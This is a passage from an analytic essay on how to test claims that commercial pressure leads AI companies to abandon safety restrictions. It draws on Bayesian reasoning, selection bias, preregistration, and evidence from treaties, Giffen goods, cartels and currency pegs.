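Finding fewer than four surviving restrictions in ten cases would be only weak evidence for the claim. If actors really abandoned only 70 per cent of costly restrictions, the claim would be wrong, but researchers would still find fewer than four survivors about 65 per cent of the time.

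Independence is hard to assume for AI restrictions, because a few companies write most of the important rules and copy one another. Suppose the ten restrictions come from five companies, two from each, and each company either keeps both or drops both. Four or more restrictions then survive only if at least two companies keep theirs. The chance of that is about 8 per cent, so it would no longer be very surprising.

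Small samples make the comparative version hard to test too. Suppose actors abandon 60 per cent of restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness and 30 per cent of those that barely reduce it. If researchers studied ten of each, they would still have about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least as many abandonments in the second group as in the first. A tie in such a small study should lower confidence in the comparative version without ruling it out.

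### How much does one more abandonment add?

When a company drops a safety rule, how strongly the news supports the claim depends on how likely a rival view made it, though people often treat it as strong support. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the new odds between two views equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence on the first view divided by its probability on the second.

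On one view, 90 per cent of costly restrictions are abandoned within five years. Someone who thinks usefulness pressure is strong but that regulators sometimes outweigh it might put the figure at 80 per cent. If an observer starts by giving each view a 50 per cent chance, one abandonment within five years raises the first view's chance to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. Ten in a row would raise it to only 76 per cent.

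A restriction that survives should change an observer's belief much more than one that is abandoned, because survival is twice as likely under the rival view. One survival lowers the probability of the first view from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, and it takes about six abandonments to bring it back to 50 per cent.

Abandonments are more informative when the rival view is that costly restrictions last. If the rival view were that only 30 per cent are abandoned within five years, a single abandonment would raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 75 per cent. A broken promise should therefore worry people who trusted company promises much more than it worries people who expected most of them to fail.

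The strict law rules out any surviving restriction, so one genuine case would reduce its probability to zero. But researchers make mistakes. If they wrongly record one in twenty abandoned restrictions as still in force, and the rival is the 80 per cent view, one apparent survivor would lower the strict law's probability from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. A second, independent one would lower it to about 4 per cent.

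### Why write the test down first?

Researchers who already know the outcomes can usually find a definition that gives the answer they want. They might try three thresholds for counting a restriction as burdensome, three deadlines, and two rules for partial loosening, which makes 18 possible tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of showing a pattern where none exists, the chance of at least one false pattern would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. These tests would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

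Case studies are no safer from selective reporting. *Of Bias and Blind Selection* (Jacobs 2019) reviewed 58 articles from leading journals that used qualitative evidence, either alone or with statistics. None reported a null result on a main hypothesis, and only one drew attention to an observation that went against its conclusions, even though real history rarely fits a hypothesis that neatly.

His remedy is for researchers to register their tests before they see the evidence. They can still explore the data afterwards, but can't present that exploration as a test. Registration works best when nobody could easily have seen the evidence beforehand, the new evidence is independent of the old, and the researchers can say precisely what they will look for.

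Some Bayesians object that evidence supports a hypothesis equally well no matter when someone thought of it. Jacobs agrees, for a researcher who takes all the evidence into account. But researchers have good career reasons to leave some out, and readers can't tell whether they did. That seems right, and the debate about AI restrictions has the same problem, because many of the people in it also campaign for or against regulation.

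The events can already have happened when the test is written down. Neumark (2001), in *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases*, worried that economists studying minimum wages kept getting results that matched their earlier ones. In May 1997 he wrote down how he would study the federal increases of October 1996 and September 1997. The first increase had already happened, but the employment data he needed weren't public yet, and referees reviewed his plan before he saw any of the figures. He acknowledged the drawback that such a design discards all the earlier data.

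Anyone who tests the claim about AI today already knows about ChatGPT's plugins and Anthropic's rewritten policy, so those cases can suggest a hypothesis but can't test it blind. Researchers could instead write down their definitions before applying them to companies they haven't studied, internal documents that a court hasn't released, or restrictions whose deadlines haven't arrived.

### What existing evidence could refute

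The strict law is the easiest to refute. If it covers every technology, one well-documented restriction that held would be enough, and researchers can search decades of records from the past century for one. If it covers only AI, a counterexample may take longer to appear. A rule that a company adopted in 2023 and dropped in 2025 already counts as abandoned, but a rule adopted in 2023 and kept can't count as a five-year survivor until 2028. A tally of such rules at the end of 2026 could therefore contain only abandonments, unless researchers used methods that count the years a rule has lasted so far.

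Older cases could also count against the statistical version, once somebody has listed them without selecting by outcome. For AI, the small number of independent companies will still make this version hard to test after the deadlines pass.

To refute the comparative version, researchers need cost estimates made in advance for both cheap and expensive restrictions. Regulated industries are a more promising source than AI laboratories, because governments often publish a rule's estimated cost before adopting it.

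The tendency version is the hardest to refute because the best evidence against it would be a lack of pressure inside organisations that rarely release their internal records. Even a clear counterexample in one industry might only narrow the conditions under which the tendency holds. Its defenders should say in advance how many counterexamples would lead them to abandon it.

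## Whether the cited examples are a fair sample

Ten abandoned restrictions don't suggest that abandonment is common unless they were chosen without regard to how they ended. Most published lists don't meet this condition. Journalists write about a safety promise when a company breaks it, and researchers who want examples of restraint look for them. Both kinds of list have *selection bias*, the error that arises when the choice of cases is related to how they turned out.

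Suppose actors abandon 40 of 100 restrictions within five years and keep the other 60. If journalists write about 80 per cent of those abandoned but only 10 per cent of those kept, readers hear of 32 that failed and 6 that survived. Even if every article is accurate, 84 per cent of the restrictions readers know about failed, more than double the true figure of 40 per cent.

Reading more articles doesn't reduce the error. If there were 1,000 restrictions and journalists covered them at the same rates, readers would hear of 320 abandonments and 60 survivals, which is still 84 per cent. The size of the error depends on how much more likely journalists are to cover an abandonment than a survival, and in this example they are eight times more likely. The table shows what share of restrictions would actually have been abandoned if the reported figure were 84 per cent at other ratios.

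| How many times likelier journalists are to cover an abandonment | True share abandoned |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 84% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 16 | 25% |

No one knows how much coverage broken AI restrictions get relative to kept ones, but they probably get more. A company that continues to keep a promise usually gives reporters nothing new to write about.

### Why broken promises come to mind

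Memory can add a further bias. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it goes wrong when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. Most participants (105) chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

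In a second experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, made up of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. People who tried to write down the names remembered 12.3 of the famous ones on average and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people had to say whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

The people in the experiment had heard every name, so selective reporting can't explain their mistake. Someone who had read about all 100 restrictions could make the same mistake if the broken ones were more memorable. The experiment is weaker evidence about how large the error would be, since people only had to confuse 19 with 20. But selective reporting and memorability can add up. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought homicide killed more people than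 suicide, although suicide killed twice as many. It suggests this may be because people talk more about murders.

Tversky and Kahneman also imagined a clinician judging whether a patient will attempt suicide. Nearly all the suicidal patients he can remember were severely depressed, so he concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, though only a minority of depressed patients do. People make the same mistake about AI when they notice that nearly every rule a company dropped was expensive and conclude that companies drop most of their expensive rules. If companies drop 27 of 100 expensive rules and 3 of 100 cheap ones, 90 per cent of the dropped rules are expensive, but 73 per cent of the expensive rules remain in place.

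### Adding the missing cases

Political scientists used to study revolutions by examining countries that had them, and economic growth by examining countries whose economies grew. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested three respected arguments of this kind on a wider range of cases.

One argument was that repressing workers helps a poor country grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled labour. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (unions were free) to 4 (unions were illegal, wholly controlled or violently suppressed). She then compared these scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

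| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that repression accounts for |
|---|---|
| East Asian countries | 56% |
| Developing countries in general | 7% |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

Among developing countries as a whole, the more repressive ones grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Governments of slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often, but scholars trying to explain fast growth hadn't looked at those countries.

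The East Asian comparison misleads even if a scholar chose those countries only because they knew the region. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region in effect selects for fast growth. Studying only today's leading AI developers could cause a similar problem. If burdensome restrictions make companies fall behind, the ones that kept them may no longer count as leading.

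Geddes's second test examined Theda Skocpol's argument in *States and Social Revolutions* that foreign military threats lead to revolution where certain social conditions hold, such as independent peasant villages and a powerful landowning class. Skocpol relied mainly on France, Russia and China, though she also examined a few countries without revolutions to check other parts of her argument. Geddes found nine Latin American countries that met the social conditions, then looked for revolutions within twenty years of a serious military defeat and found only one, in Bolivia. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, and the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua did not follow such a defeat.

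The third argument came from the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that groups competing for income would eventually learn that inflation gained them nothing. His study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation was 10 per cent, down from 84 per cent in 1955. Figures up to 1972 show no sign that anyone had learned this, and Geddes attributes the brief fall to the policies of a conservative government.

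The end date matters just as much for AI. A history of OpenAI's models that ends in March 2023 shows the company connecting its chatbot to the internet, while one that ends in October 2026 shows it taking live internet access away from its models during training. Researchers should choose a study's end date before they know what will have happened by then.

Geddes showed that the original cases couldn't support the conclusions of the three arguments. She doesn't claim to have refuted any of the arguments. Her repression scores are rough, she didn't control for other causes of growth, and she didn't choose the Latin American countries at random. Her finding is still enough reason to suspect that lists of broken AI promises have the same problem.

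*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case-study research, holds that selection bias matters even to researchers who don't want to generalise, so it also matters to someone explaining a single case. For example, a writer might say that competition led Anthropic, in February 2026, to drop its commitment to pause. But Anthropic also had competitors while it kept the commitment, so the writer needs to show that something about the competition had changed.

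### Survivors that gave up little

People who collect examples of restraint have the opposite bias. If a collector drew on the same 100 restrictions and found 30 of the 60 that survived but only 2 of the 40 that were abandoned, restrictions would seem to survive 94 per cent of the time (30 of 32).

Even a complete list of restrictions that survived can mislead if most of them required little. Downs and colleagues, who suggested that states may choose treaties that are easy to keep, looked for this pattern in real agreements. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of missile launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to cut emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they made most of the cuts before ratifying it.

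Some agreements did require a lot. From 1978, a treaty on pollution from ships required oil tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which cost money and left less room for cargo. Compliance was almost perfect, but ports could detain a tanker that broke the rule, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues also found that enforcement had grown as trade agreements and European integration became more demanding. They concede that their argument fails if states rarely have much to gain by cheating.

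In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked the related question of whether states comply with a treaty because they signed it, or whether the states that sign are those that would have complied anyway. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. The unobserved factors that led states to sign also made them more likely to comply, and once she accounted for those factors, the promise seemed to have little effect.

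Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract states that are already inclined to comply and make them comply more. They objected to the strong assumptions in von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and those of Simmons's earlier study.

Their main point is right, and it applies to AI companies too. A cautious company may be more likely to adopt a safety rule, and the rule may then make it more cautious, but this doesn't establish how much the rule contributes. If cautious companies keep a rule for ten years, that doesn't show that a reckless company would keep it as long.

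### Rules that nobody adopted

Suppose a developer considers 20 safety rules, adopts the 15 that would reduce usefulness least and rejects the 5 that would reduce it most. Ten years later, all 15 are still in force. A study of whether adopted rules were later abandoned would show a 100 per cent survival rate, but it would leave out the 5 rules the developer rejected because of usefulness pressure.

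The few burdensome rules that companies adopt may also have unusual support, perhaps from a founder who cares deeply about the danger. If that support lasts, it could hide the effect of the burden, just as strict enforcement can when governments restrict what they fear most.

A list of restrictions in force today contains too many long-lived ones because they stay on the list for longer. Suppose that every January people adopt ten restrictions that last one year and ten that last ten years. After a decade, a list made in July will contain 10 of the short-lived kind and 100 of the long-lived kind. Long-lived restrictions will make up about 91 per cent of the list, although they are only half of those adopted.

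Engineers may also be ignoring some of the restrictions that appear to have survived, and outsiders can miss this, just as they can mistake a cartel for honest competition.

### What trackers and collections can support

Gallagher bases her "consistent pattern" on Watchtower, the Midas Project's dashboard of policy changes and violations. The dashboard is good evidence that companies sometimes abandon promises under commercial pressure, and a record of each case helps researchers study how that happens. But to estimate how often it happens, they would also need to know how many times companies kept a promise that conflicted with a release. A company that delays a launch by two weeks to finish a safety test may never mention the delay.

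Gallagher's pattern covers only four companies. She also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The other eight may have kept their promises better or worse than these four. It is reasonable to worry most about the four in her article because their models are among the most capable, but that doesn't make them representative.

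Downs and colleagues argue that selection distorts lists of violations less than lists of treaties, at least for studying why states cheat. States mostly avoid treaties that would tempt them to cheat, so such treaties are rare, but the few that exist should produce many of the violations. A company tracker may likewise be good for studying why promises fail, even though it gives no failure rate.

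The tracker could support much stronger conclusions if the Midas Project also published a count of the commitments that companies had neither changed nor broken. Anyone who checks policies for changes will already have seen many of these.

AI Impacts finds its candidate cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. This favours cases that are easy to remember, but that doesn't matter for testing the claim that usefulness pressure always defeats restrictions. One lasting restriction that meant giving up something useful would refute the claim, however researchers found it.

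The method is much less suitable for finding out what makes restrictions last. If every surviving restriction in a collection followed a memorable accident, perhaps accidents help restrictions last, but abandoned restrictions may have followed accidents just as often. The research on villages that share fisheries and forests avoids this problem because it includes failures.

Combining a tracker of abandoned restrictions with a collection of surviving ones wouldn't produce a fair sample. If one list has 30 abandonments and the other has 30 survivals, the resulting 50 per cent abandonment rate reflects only how hard each list's compilers searched.

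The comparative version of the claim can sometimes be tested even when coverage is biased. Suppose companies abandon 30 of 50 expensive restrictions and 10 of 50 cheap ones. The odds of abandonment are 30 to 20 for the expensive restrictions and 10 to 40 for the cheap ones, so the first are six times the second. If journalists again cover 80 per cent of abandonments and 10 per cent of survivals in both groups, readers see odds of 24 to 2 for the expensive restrictions and 8 to 4 for the cheap ones. Both are far too high, but the odds for the expensive restrictions are still six times those for the cheap ones.

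This works only if a restriction's cost doesn't affect coverage, but it probably does, because a broken promise worth $100 million makes a better story. If journalists covered only 20 per cent of the cases where cheap restrictions were abandoned, readers would see odds of 2 to 4 in the cheap group, and the odds of abandonment would seem 24 times higher for expensive restrictions.

### Listing restrictions before they succeed or fail

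Geddes's remedy is to define the full set of cases to which a claim should apply, then study all of them or a random sample. For AI, researchers could use archived web pages to list every written restriction that the 12 companies adopted in 2024, then track each one until the end of 2029. They would have to include restrictions at companies that later closed or merged. They could also keep a separate list of proposals that companies or legislatures rejected.

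Selecting restrictions by the date they were adopted keeps long-lived ones from being overrepresented in the sample. If researchers can only list the restrictions in force on a certain day, they should measure survival from that day onward and compare restrictions of similar age.

Chayes and Chayes, two of the scholars Downs and colleagues were arguing against, held in *On compliance* (1993) that the general level of compliance with international agreements is "inherently unverifiable by empirical procedures". The same is probably true of restrictions in general, because nobody could list them all. A study of 12 companies over a few years would avoid this objection, but its results would apply mainly to those companies.

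Even a small random sample can give a better estimate than press coverage. If companies abandoned 40 per cent of 1,000 restrictions, a random sample of 50 would give an estimate between about 26 and 54 per cent roughly 95 times in 100. The 380 cases that journalists covered would give 84 per cent. Researchers would still need audits or inside information to discover which of the 50 restrictions people had quietly stopped following.

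Such a sample could also help correct existing lists. Suppose that companies had abandoned 20 of the 50 restrictions in the random sample, and that journalists had covered 12 of those abandonments but only 3 of the 30 restrictions that survived. Abandonments would then be six times as likely to get coverage, and a list in which 84 per cent of restrictions failed would imply a true rate of about 47 per cent.

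## How economists test similar claims about demand, cartels and currency pegs

Economists have tested three claims similar to the one about AI restrictions: that people buy less of a good when its price rises, that cartels collapse because each member gains by cheating, and that governments give up fixed exchange rates when defending them becomes costly. In each case an incentive pushes towards one outcome, and many economists once expected that outcome almost every time. Researchers have since found exceptions to all three claims, and much of the progress has come from working out where the exceptions occur.

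### What the law of demand leaves free to change

According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises, as long as their money incomes, their tastes and all other prices stay the same. These conditions don't hold constant how much their money can buy. When bread becomes more expensive compared with other food, people have a reason to eat less of it. But the higher price also makes people who live on bread poorer, and people who become poorer often eat more bread.

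Suppose a labourer has $4 a day for food and needs 2,500 calories. A loaf costs $1 and provides 1,000 calories, while a portion of meat costs $2 and provides 500. He prefers meat, so he buys as much as he can while still getting enough calories, which comes to two loaves and one portion of meat. If the price of a loaf rises to $1.60, he can reach 2,500 calories only by giving up meat and buying two and a half loaves, so the higher price makes him eat more bread. At $2 a loaf he can afford only two loaves, so he eats less bread again and goes hungry.

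Economists call this Giffen behaviour, after Robert Giffen, whom Alfred Marshall credited with the idea in 1895. Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, use a standard formula to show when it can happen:

> price elasticity = substitution effect − (budget share × wealth elasticity)

An elasticity here is the percentage change in the amount people buy when price or wealth rises by 1 per cent. The substitution effect is never positive. Suppose it is −0.2 for rice, and people buy 0.8 per cent less rice when they become 1 per cent richer. If rice takes up 60 per cent of their budget, the price elasticity is −0.2 + (0.6 × 0.8), or +0.28, and they buy more rice when its price rises. If rice takes up only 5 per cent, the elasticity is −0.16 and the law of demand holds.

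The theory therefore allowed exceptions, but for a century nobody confirmed one. Textbooks gave potatoes in the Irish famine of 1845–1849 as an example, but a blight had destroyed much of the crop, so the Irish as a whole could hardly have eaten more of them. Laboratory researchers found Giffen behaviour in rats choosing between root beer and a quinine solution, and in smokers with a limited budget of puffs. In 1966 the economist George Stigler argued that anyone who disproved the law in a real market would become famous, so the "total absence of exceptions is not from lack of trying to find them".

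His argument works only if researchers looked where an exception would be visible. Most studied whole markets, where a few very poor households can eat more of a food as its price rises while total consumption falls because everyone else eats less.

### Subsidised rice and wheat in two Chinese provinces

Even in records of the right households, a rise in demand can look like Giffen behaviour. If people want more rice, its price and the amount they buy both go up. Jensen and Miller avoided this problem by changing the price themselves.

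Jensen and Miller recruited 1,300 poor urban households, half in Hunan, where the staple food is rice, and half in Gansu, where it is wheat. All were below their local poverty line, typically between $0.41 and $0.82 per person a day. They randomly assigned each household to a control group or to one of three groups that received vouchers for five months in 2006. The vouchers took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off the price of each 500 grams of the staple, which normally cost 1.2 yuan in Hunan and 1.04 yuan in Gansu. Interviewers recorded everything each person had eaten the previous day, once before the subsidy, once during it and once after it ended.

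The theory predicts Giffen behaviour only among people who are poor but not too poor. Like the labourer facing $2 loaves, a household that eats almost nothing but rice has no meat to give up. Jensen and Miller calculated that the cheapest adequate diet would get about 80 per cent of its calories from the staple. They split the Hunan households at that level, based on what each household ate before the vouchers arrived. For Gansu they used 70 per cent, because people there also ate wheat foods that the subsidy didn't cover.

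| Households, by share of calories from the staple | Change in staple eaten when its price rises by 1% |
|---|---|
| Hunan, all | +0.24% (weak evidence) |
| Hunan, up to 80% | +0.47% |
| Hunan, 60–80% | +0.64% |
| Hunan, over 80% | −0.59% |
| Gansu, all | −0.35% (could be chance) |
| Gansu, up to 70% | +0.02% (could be chance) |
| Gansu, 40–60% | +1.07% (weak evidence) |

In a typical Hunan household below the 80 per cent line, each person would eat about 15 grams more rice a day if its price rose by 10 per cent. Households that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person also ate about 1.1 per cent less meat for each 1 per cent rise in the price of rice, as the theory predicts.

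The most worrying alternative explanation is that households sold their vouchers. The subsidy would then have been a cash gift, and people with more cash eat less rice even if its price hasn't changed. Jensen and Miller handed out the vouchers monthly, required a signature for each one and threatened to expel anyone who sold them. Their audits found no cheating.

The Hunan result is strong. It came from random assignment, it held for dividing lines anywhere between 70 and 90 per cent, and the poorest households responded in the opposite direction, which a general suspicion of subsidised rice wouldn't explain.

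The Gansu result is much weaker. Jensen and Miller found a positive effect there only after narrowing the sample, and they acknowledge the danger of searching many ranges for a result. They plausibly suggest that the result differed because only a quarter of Gansu households reported eating any meat, so most had none to cut back on, and because the vouchers covered flour but not ready-made noodles or bread, so people could switch between forms of wheat. When they looked only at households that ate some meat, or only at those that bought little ready-made wheat food, they again found Giffen behaviour. But they chose these conditions after seeing disappointing first results, so the Gansu data support the theory only slightly, though they suggest a good hypothesis for another experiment.

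### How the law survived its exception

The households in Hunan would have refuted the law of demand if it were a strict law about every consumer. Economists can still use it to predict sales across a whole market, or what better-off people will buy. They have reason not to rely on it when a household is close to hunger, gets most of its calories from one cheap food and still eats some better food that it could give up.

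These conditions limit where the law applies, but it can still be tested because researchers can check the conditions before the price changes. Jensen and Miller classified each household by what it ate in April, then observed what it did in September.

The exception may also be common even if market figures don't show it. Nearly two-thirds of the Hunan sample fell in the range where the estimated effect was positive, and about 90 million people in China lived below the poverty lines that Jensen and Miller used to find their households. A subsidy meant to improve such people's diets could do little for their nutrition, even though the law of demand describes the national rice market well.

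Usefulness pressure could have similar exceptions if the alarm that a more capable AI causes outweighs the extra profit from releasing it. Researchers would have to say in advance which systems are that alarming, as Jensen and Miller did with diets.

### Why a cartel member might not cheat

Cartels are closer to the AI case because they involve companies restraining themselves. Members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, usually by limiting what they sell, but each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Stigler argued in 1964 that this temptation makes cartels fundamentally unstable. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that many economists followed him in thinking that cartels must fail.

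Later theorists pointed out that a member who cheats today may lose the profits of cooperating tomorrow. In the simplest model, *n* identical companies share the cartel's profit equally. One that cheats takes the whole industry's profit for one period, after which cooperation ends and nobody earns anything extra. Cooperation pays if

> 1/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

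where δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Suppose five companies share $100 million a year. Each of them can have $20 million every year or nearly $100 million once, so cooperating pays if next year's dollar is worth at least 80 cents today. With ten companies, it has to be worth at least 90 cents.

A period is the time the other companies need to discover the cheating. If they discover it within a month, the cheat gains only one month of the industry's profit. Companies that value next year's dollar at 80 cents value next month's at about 98 cents, and the same formula then allows a cartel of up to 54 members. So economists can't use the model to predict whether cartels will collapse until someone measures how patient the companies are and how quickly they catch one another cheating.

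Firms are tempted to cheat at every value of δ, but the gain from cheating outweighs the benefit of cooperating only at some values. Anyone who says that competition must defeat an agreement among AI companies needs to explain why those companies would be too impatient, or too slow to notice a breach, to sustain it.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's review compares studies of hundreds of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards. Average durations ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the study, but many cartels broke up in less than a year and others lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

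Stigler was therefore right about many cartels and wrong about many others. Levenstein and Suslow suggest comparing cartels with ordinary companies. About 62 per cent of new American firms left their industry within five years, and by that standard a typical cartel life of five or six years isn't especially short.

Part of the variation between studies comes from how researchers handled cartels that didn't end by themselves. Suslow studied 71 international cartels from the years between the world wars, many of which were still operating when the Second World War stopped them. The average duration was 8.3 years for all the cartels but only 3.7 years for the 28 that ended for other reasons, because the cartels that the war interrupted tended to be the durable ones. Even 8.3 years is probably too low, since it treats the outbreak of war as the natural end of every cartel still operating.

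It can also be hard to say when a cartel has ended. For example, one study recorded international sulphur cartels that started in 1907, 1922, 1934 and 1947 and lasted 3, 10, 5 and 11 years. Someone could count these as four failures or as 29 years of cooperation out of 51. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter argued that even a price war might not mean a cartel has failed, because members may start one to punish suspected cheating and then go back to cooperating. Levenstein and Suslow accept that the threat of a price war can hold a cartel together, but found that an actual price war was rarely a sign of success.

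### What ends them

Cheating has caused fewer cartel breakups than Stigler's argument suggests. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of 19 industries, new competitors were the main cause of just over a third of breakups. Disagreements over how to share the market or adjust the agreement caused about a quarter, and cheating caused fewer than a tenth. Other researchers attributed 24 to 59 per cent of breakups to internal conflict, but they counted cheating and disagreements together.

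A new competitor is not bound by a cartel's agreement but benefits from the high prices its members maintain. New competitors brought down several vitamin cartels in the 1990s. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned their agreement the following year.

That example comes from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010; final journal version 2011), a later study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a standard deviation of 5.8. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less. Of those that lasted more than five years, a third lasted more than ten.

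Levenstein and Suslow used a *proportional hazards model* to estimate how different conditions changed the hazard. The model starts with a baseline hazard that can vary with a cartel's age, then multiplies it by a fixed number for each condition. For instance, if the baseline were 10 per cent a year and an active trade association halved it, a cartel with such an association would have a hazard of 5 per cent a year. They estimated separately the risk that a cartel would collapse by itself and the risk that the authorities would break it up.

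| Condition | Risk of collapsing by itself | Risk that authorities end it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association helps run the cartel | Lower | Higher |
| Members retaliate against cheats | Higher | Lower |
| Members divide up territories or customers | No clear effect | Lower |
| Cartel has more members | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Year is after 1995, when enforcement tightened | Higher | Higher |

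Trade associations helped cartels hold together, but they also helped the authorities find them. A researcher who combined the risk of breaking up with the risk of being caught could easily have concluded that trade associations make no difference.

A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share, often by making members who had sold too much buy from them. These cartels were significantly less likely to collapse. Cartels were more likely to collapse if one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, since a company close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits. General interest rates made no clear difference.

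The result for retaliation is harder to interpret. Punishing cheats may have destroyed trust, but members who were already quarrelling would also have punished one another more. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, and Levenstein and Suslow's data don't show when a cartel adopted each practice. The same doubt applies to compensation schemes, because companies that trust each other may agree on them more easily.

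### The official cause and the real one

Almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels ended when the authorities intervened. That figure may understate the role of economic pressure, because some members went to the authorities when their cartel was no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, which had stopped having much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc kept quiet about another cartel, in a chemical called methylglucamine, that controlled the whole world market.

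An official record would list antitrust enforcement as the cause of the first breakup, but competition from outside the cartel seems to explain why Rhône-Poulenc chose to confess to that cartel rather than another. An AI company's announcement that it has replaced a safety rule for legal or technical reasons could be incomplete in the same way. Researchers could check which other rules the company kept even though the same reasons applied equally to them.

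### The cartels that nobody catches

All 81 cartels in the study had been convicted, so the sample excludes cartels that escaped detection or were still running. This could make the average duration too high, because cartels that collapse within months may never attract attention, or too low, because the most disciplined cartels may never be caught. Levenstein and Suslow think their estimate may be too high, but nobody can measure the cartels that stayed secret.

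Better enforcement can make cartels appear more durable. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang predicted that a crackdown would cause the least stable cartels to disband at once, so the authorities would then catch the more stable ones. Suppose 50 cartels would last three years and another 50 would last twelve. If the crackdown makes all the short-lived ones disband before they are investigated, the average lifespan of the cartels caught will rise, even though the policy has ended half of all cartels. Levenstein and Suslow found this pattern in the period after 1995, when the cartels caught most recently had lasted longer than those caught first.

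Public registers help with this problem. A 1956 British law required companies to register agreements restricting competition, and the economist George Symeonidis used the records to compare 71 industries that had cartels with 80 that didn't. A register of AI companies' safety commitments would give researchers a similar list, including commitments that companies kept without publicity. It would still miss unwritten practices, such as a habit of delaying risky releases.

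### Currency pegs and the cost of defending them

When a government pegs its currency, it promises to keep the exchange rate with another currency fixed or nearly fixed. If investors expect the government to break the promise, they sell the currency. The central bank can buy it back with its reserves and raise interest rates to make holding it more attractive. High interest rates hurt borrowers, banks and people looking for work, so the government can save the peg only by accepting this harm.

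In September 1992 Sweden's central bank raised its marginal lending rate to 500 per cent to defend the krona's peg against speculators. The peg survived, but when investors attacked it again in November, Sweden let the krona float. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), the economists Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argued that most central banks have the means to defeat an attack if they are willing to sacrifice every other goal. Governments are rarely willing to do so, and investors know it. Obstfeld and Rogoff found that, apart from some very small or dependent economies, only a handful of countries had kept a tight peg for five years or more.

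This is a better claim than "pegs eventually fail", because it includes a deadline and anyone can check it against published exchange rates. But Obstfeld and Rogoff were writing soon after currency crises in Europe and Mexico, when a list of long-standing pegs was bound to be short. Hong Kong, which pegged its currency to the American dollar in 1983, kept the peg through the Asian crisis that followed in 1997–98, even though overnight interest rates briefly rose above 200 per cent.

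Interest rates are available daily, but they are a flawed measure of what a peg costs because they depend partly on the outcome researchers want to explain. Investors demand higher rates when they expect a peg to fail, so the cost is highest for pegs that already look likely to fail. Similarly, if each AI company expects its rivals to drop a safety rule, keeping the rule may look more expensive because everyone thinks it won't last. This is another reason to estimate the cost of a rule at the time a company adopts it.

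Michael Klein and Jay Shambaugh, in *The Dynamics of Exchange Rate Regimes* (2008), tracked how pegs begin, end and return. They classified countries by how their exchange rates behaved, not by what their governments announced. A currency broadly counted as pegged in a given year if it stayed within 2 per cent either side of a fixed rate. Many pegs broke early, but those that survived the first few years became less likely to break. Countries that abandoned a peg often soon adopted one again.

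Counting pegs that return after a break changes the picture considerably. Suppose a country repeatedly pegs its currency for three years and then lets it float for one. The currency is pegged 75 per cent of the time, even though the pegs are short enough to seem to support the idea of a mirage. Importers who want a stable price for the next shipment may care most about how much of the time the currency is pegged, while someone with a twenty-year loan in a foreign currency cares about the breaks, because one devaluation can ruin them.

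### Applying these methods to AI

Researchers studying AI restrictions could count the way cartel researchers do. Levenstein and Suslow observed 81 endings in 654 cartel-years (years in which a cartel was operating and could have broken up), a hazard of about 12 per cent a year. Rules still in force can enter the same calculation, because each year a rule survives counts even if nobody knows when it will end. A company that kept a rule from 2023 to 2026 would add three rule-years and no abandonment. This avoids the error of studying only rules that have already ended, as in the group of interwar cartels with an average life of 3.7 years.

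Based on the cartel evidence, researchers could also check whether a large developer stands outside an agreement, whether any member is short of cash, and whether members have settled in advance what happens when circumstances change. If a company drops a rule and later restores it, researchers should record both dates so that they can calculate how long each period with or without the rule lasted and how much of the time the rule was in force.

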